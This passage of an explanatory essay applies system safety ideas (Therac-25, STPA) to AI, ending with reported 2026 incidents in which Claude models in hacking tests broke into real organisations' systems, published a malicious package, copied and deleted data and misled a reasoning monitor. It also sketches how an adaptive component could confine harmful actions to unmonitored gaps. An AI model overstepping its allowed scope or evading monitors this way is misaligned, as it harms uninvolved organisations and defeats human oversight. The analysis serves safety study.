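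The American Physical Society considered an attack by one or ten North Korean missiles, a much smaller threat than the Soviet one, and still concluded that telling warheads from decoys is an unsolved problem. An attacker could release metal-coated balloons that look like warheads to radar and infrared sensors, put the warhead itself in a balloon, or release objects that all look different so that the warhead does not stand out.

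American tests have not been much like this. The system that now defends the continental United States has hit its target in 11 of 20 intercept tests since 1999. When the tests included decoys, the testers made them much brighter or much dimmer than the warhead and programmed the interceptor beforehand to use the difference. Lamb, the physicist who chaired the society's study, adds in the lecture slides *Golden Dome* (2026) that the tests appear never to have included complex countermeasures.

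A learned system trained on data from such tests might do very well in the next test, like the temperature sensors in the invented example, and then fail against a country that had chosen its decoys more carefully. The Pentagon could build harder decoys to train on, just as KataGo's developers added new positions, but it would be guessing at what the enemy had built. Watching foreign missile tests would help only in part. The American Physical Society thinks that ground tests, which nobody else could see, might be adequate for a balloon that hides a warhead.

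## Safety beyond the component: the Therac-25, and Anthropic's 2026 test incidents

The Therac-25 was a radiation machine for treating cancer, built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987, it accidentally gave six patients massive overdoses, and three of them died as a result. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that no official body ever investigated the accidents. The fullest account is *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), which is based on publicly available documents.

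### The turntable and the timing error

The Therac-25 treated patients with either electrons or X-rays. In electron treatment, magnets spread a weak electron beam before it reached the patient. In X-ray treatment, a beam with roughly 100 times the current struck a metal target, which turned it into X-rays. A turntable moved the equipment for each treatment into the beam's path. It also had a third position, with a mirror and a lamp, which operators used to aim the machine. The main danger was that the high-current beam would fire with the turntable in the wrong position.

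An earlier model, the Therac-20, had separate circuits and mechanical interlocks that stopped the beam in such cases. AECL left them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software for the same checks. Yet the machine's first safety analysis ignored software errors, as *The Therac-25 Incidents* points out. The analysis put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong mode at four in a billion, without explanation.

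In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she needed "e" for electrons. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and finished the form within a few seconds. The software had already begun setting the machine's magnets for X-rays, which took about eight seconds. A programming mistake made it miss most changes during that time. Another part of the program read the correction and moved the turntable to the electron position, so the machine fired an X-ray current through the electron equipment. Only someone who typed quickly could trigger this, so slow and careful testing was unlikely to find it.

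The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". The operator's manual did not explain the number. AECL described it as "dose input 2", meaning the dose had been either too high or too low. The screen also wrongly showed that the patient had received only a small part of the planned dose. Operators were used to harmless malfunctions, and a therapist at another clinic reported about 40 on some days. The operator in Tyler pressed the key to proceed, and the beam fired again. The patient received about 100 times the planned dose and died five months later.

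### AECL's repairs

AECL's responses to the six accidents show how long it took to suspect the software.

| Date | Place | AECL's response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | Told the hospital that the machine could not have done this |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | Blamed a switch that sensed the turntable's position, and changed the design |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Wrote that neither the machine nor the operator could have caused the injury |
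| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Could not reproduce the fault, and suggested an electric shock |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Told hospitals to disable the key that moved the cursor up |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | Found a second software error |

After the Hamilton accident, AECL's engineers could not make the switch fail again, but they claimed that the new design was at least 100,000 times safer. Leveson and Turner report that the Yakima machine already had the new design when it injured a patient that December. The timing error was discovered only because the physicist and the operator in Tyler practised until they could reproduce Malfunction 54.

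The second software error was in a counter. While an operator set up a treatment, the program repeatedly ran a routine that added 1 to a variable, and any value other than zero meant that the program still had to check the turntable. The variable was one byte long and could hold only the numbers from 0 to 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. If the operator pressed "set" at that moment, the software skipped the check. In Yakima the turntable was still in the position for aiming, with nothing to spread or weaken the beam.

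A tester who left the turntable in the wrong position and pressed "set" 100 times, at random moments, would have had a 68 per cent chance of missing this fault, since $(255/256)^{100} \approx 0.68$. Correcting the timing error did not fix the counter, and correcting both would not have fixed any third error. As long as the software was the only barrier, a single mistake anywhere in it could kill someone. Under pressure from the US Food and Drug Administration, AECL eventually added hardware that shut off the beam independently of the software.

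### Reliable and unsafe, unreliable and safe

The Therac-25's software was reliable by ordinary standards, since it worked thousands of times between accidents. Leveson and Turner think this was part of the problem, because AECL took the record as proof of safety. Leveson argues that safety depends on what happens when a component does something wrong or unexpected, which depends on everything around the component.

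The Therac-20 was safe even though one of its components, the software, was unreliable. After the Therac-25 accidents, a physicist at the University of Chicago found the same timing error in the Therac-20's software. Students there had been typing unusual combinations of settings, and the machine kept blowing fuses. The error could have been fatal, but the old interlocks kept it from doing anything worse than that.

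Leveson has used the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in 1999 as an example of the opposite case. Its software was supposed to shut down the engines when sensors in the legs detected touchdown. The sensors sometimes sent a brief false signal when the legs unfolded high above the ground. Investigators concluded that the software had probably stored this signal and shut down the engines about 40 metres up. The sensors and the software both worked as their designers intended, but nobody had told the programmers that the software had to ignore the early signal.

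This kind of accident seems to be the more common one. Leveson and Turner call the Therac-25 unusual because it involved coding errors. They attribute most computer-related accidents to faulty requirements, a claim Leveson still made in 2020. Engineers have also moved further from the Therac-20's design. In *The Therac-25*, written 30 years later, Leveson says that the remaining hardware backups are often controlled by software themselves.

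### STPA

Leveson later developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding such problems before an accident. It treats safety as a control problem, in which people and machines send commands, receive feedback, and act on their model of the current situation. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) describes the method's origins at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and its four steps. Applied to the Therac-25, the steps would go roughly like this.

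1. *Define the losses and hazards.* The loss is an injured patient. The hazard is a state of the system that can lead to it, here a high-current beam with the turntable out of position.
2. *Draw the control structure.* The operator commands the software, the software commands the beam and the turntable, and sensors and the screen carry information back. The hospital, AECL and the regulator belong in the diagram too.
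3. *List the unsafe control actions.* A command can be unsafe because a controller gives it, fails to give it, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too early or too late. Firing the beam before the turntable is in position is one example.
4. *Look for causes.* These include coding errors, broken sensors, misleading displays and a controller's false picture of the situation, such as the operator's belief that the patient had received too little radiation.

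The hazard in step 1 is defined without reference to any particular bug. Engineers who start from that hazard can add a device that blocks the beam whenever the turntable is out of position, and it will protect against the timing error, the counter error and errors that nobody has found.

### What happened in Anthropic's tests

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models entered real organisations' computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. In these tests, built by an outside company called Irregular, a model must retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open. The models mistook real systems for part of an exercise, the reverse of the mistake in the 1979 training-tape incident.

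Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) described three of the incidents, which the company had found by searching 141,006 test runs. That search missed a fourth, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) followed, after a search of about 481 million records had found nothing else as serious.

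- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious program in a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model then entered a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It did this in four separate runs, copied user data and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's systems. It stopped when it concluded that they were real.
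- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task.

### The steps applied to the tests

The loss here is harm to organisations that had no part in the test. The hazard is that a model instructed to attack can reach systems outside the exercise. In the control structure, Anthropic writes the prompts, Irregular builds the test network, and the model sends commands on that network. Transcripts and network logs provide the feedback. Anthropic's two accounts describe the unsafe control actions and many of their causes.

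| Who acted | Unsafe control action | Cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic and Irregular | Started the tests with the internet connection open | A misunderstanding between them, and too few checks |
| Anthropic | Told the models that there was no internet, and set no limits on where they could search | It had the same false picture of the network |
| Anthropic | Switched off the safeguards that released models have | It wanted to measure the models' full ability |
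| Anthropic and Irregular | Let the runs continue for 10 to 34 hours | They lacked adequate real-time monitoring |
| The models | Attacked outside systems | They treated real systems as simulated, or assumed that a real target was allowed |
| The models | Continued despite signs of harm | They put the task first |

The first four rows are faults of the set-up, and correcting any one of them might have prevented the incidents. Anthropic first explained the incidents this way in July, when it called them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning a failure to make the model behave as its developers intend.

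In September Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation and reported two faults in the models themselves. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify what it is already doing. The other was recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this might cause harm.

Several experiments with Mythos 5 support the change. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model each piece of output from the incident separately and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies classified 79 per cent of the outputs as real, whereas the model's written reasoning during the incident had clearly identified only about 1 per cent as real. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the copies had to answer a question that the original model often did not address, but that can hardly explain such a large difference.

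In another experiment, the researchers replayed the run from just before the model committed to publishing its program, and added evidence that the internet was real. This raised the share of replays in which the model said the internet was real from about 11 to 88 per cent. But with or without the evidence, it went ahead with actions outside the test network about 45 per cent of the time. Only an unambiguous statement that it was on the live internet stopped it from publishing the program by the original route.

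The researchers also tried reminding the model which systems it was allowed to touch. It stopped at once in 90 per cent of replays if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40 per cent if it came three turns earlier. In July Anthropic had thought that clearer instructions about scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. That may still be right, since the replays began when the model was already pursuing its plan, but an instruction at the start of a 34-hour run now looks like a weak safeguard.

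The open connection is even harder to blame in a separate case, because the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a similar test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

Anthropic's response somewhat resembled that of AECL, which also named a single cause after the Hamilton accident and repaired that. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that critics complained about a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", a position it later walked back. But Anthropic found the incidents before any of the victims it could reach had noticed them, and it corrected its first account within six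 weeks. AECL recognised the first software error about ten months after the first accident, and needed a hospital physicist to find it.

### Safeguards that share the model's mistake

Anthropic also tested whether its current safeguards would have stopped the three incidents it studied in depth. The filters on its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and new monitors that can interrupt a model while it works caught the behaviour reliably. Another type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, so the monitor treated them as simulated and found that nobody was being harmed.

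The monitor relied on the same false statement as the model, so it was not an independent check, and the two failed together as redundant versions of a program can. The Therac-20's interlocks worked because they did not use the software's record of the turntable's position. The equivalent for a hacking test is a network with no route to the internet, regardless of what the model or its monitor outputs.

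Some researchers have begun to apply STPA to AI systems before anything goes wrong. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) considers a language-model agent that runs experiments inside an AI company and has access to secret code. It works through the method's steps to find ways the agent could send that code outside the company. The company could then compare the results with its safety case, the written argument that the system is safe enough to use, to look for dangers the argument had missed.

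*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies the method to a tool that uses language models to carry out STPA. Its control structure includes the language model, a layer that validates the output, a voting system, a gate on what leaves the tool, and an engineer on call. The paper argues that the main obstacle to wider use of STPA is the labour it takes, which language models could reduce. But using a model to analyse the hazards of a similar model brings back the risk of shared mistakes, so the engineer probably matters more than the number of votes.

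### Components with aims

Leveson's argument applies unchanged to most learned systems. An accurate image classifier can still contribute to a crash, and a poor one may do no harm if something else stops the car. Her more hopeful claim, that good design can make a system safe despite an untrustworthy component, is less certain when that component is a capable language model.

The Therac-25's counter reached zero independently of the turntable's position. Engineers normally assume that a component's errors are likewise independent of the gaps in its safeguards. Suppose a monitor reviews 99 per cent of a program's actions, and the program makes a harmful mistake once in 1,000 actions. If the mistakes are independent of the gaps in review, about one action in 100,000 will be harmful and go unreviewed. But the program could act as an adaptive attacker inside the system. If it aims to cause harm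 and can predict which actions the monitor will review, it can confine its harmful actions to the other 1 per cent, and the monitor will catch none of them.

System safety engineers have some experience with this, because human operators have aims too and sometimes bypass an interlock to finish a job faster. Banks require two signatures because one employee might be dishonest. In 2014 William Young and Leveson described a version of STPA for security, which considers deliberate attacks as well as accidents. The 2025 analysis of the agent with access to secret code also uses a scenario in which the agent may be trying to deceive the company. The steps still work in these cases, but an estimate of how often the component fails is of little use. Engineers need to know what the component could do if it tried, and whether the safeguards would stop it.

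Anthropic found no sign in the four incidents that a model had a goal beyond its assigned task, tried to hide its actions or worked with other models. Its letter to Congress was largely right on that point. But an assigned task can be enough to make a model search for gaps. Mythos 5 spent most of its run trying one way after another around the obstacles to its plan, which no radiation machine does. Mythos 5 also misled a monitor, though as far as Anthropic could tell it did not intend to.

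### How much of the safety comes from safeguards

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) tries to answer the harder question of whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe if they had bad aims. It rates this risk as low. The previous rating was "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary.

Three kinds of claim support the rating. The capability claim is that the models are unlikely to be good at doing serious harm in secret. The alignment claim is that they are very unlikely to have severe bad aims that Anthropic does not know about and that affect their behaviour in most situations. The third claim concerns safeguards, which Anthropic considers likely to prevent a catastrophe if the bad aims are known or appear only in certain situations, but only "somewhat likely" to do so if the aims are unknown and pervasive, a case that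 ordinary system safety leaves out.

METR, which measures models' time horizons, reviewed this part of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

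The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Similar concerns had come up before. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had also cited limited capability among its reasons for agreeing that Claude Opus 4 posed little risk. In a review of the report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) warned that models' ability to recognise tests might weaken the evidence that they were well aligned.

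Limited capability does keep risk low, just as a radiation machine with a weak beam can't give a massive overdose. But that low risk is not evidence that the interlocks work, and the protection is lost when someone builds a stronger machine. Models' time horizons have been growing quickly, and Anthropic lists as one of the report's limitations that the relevant capabilities could change suddenly as models grow.
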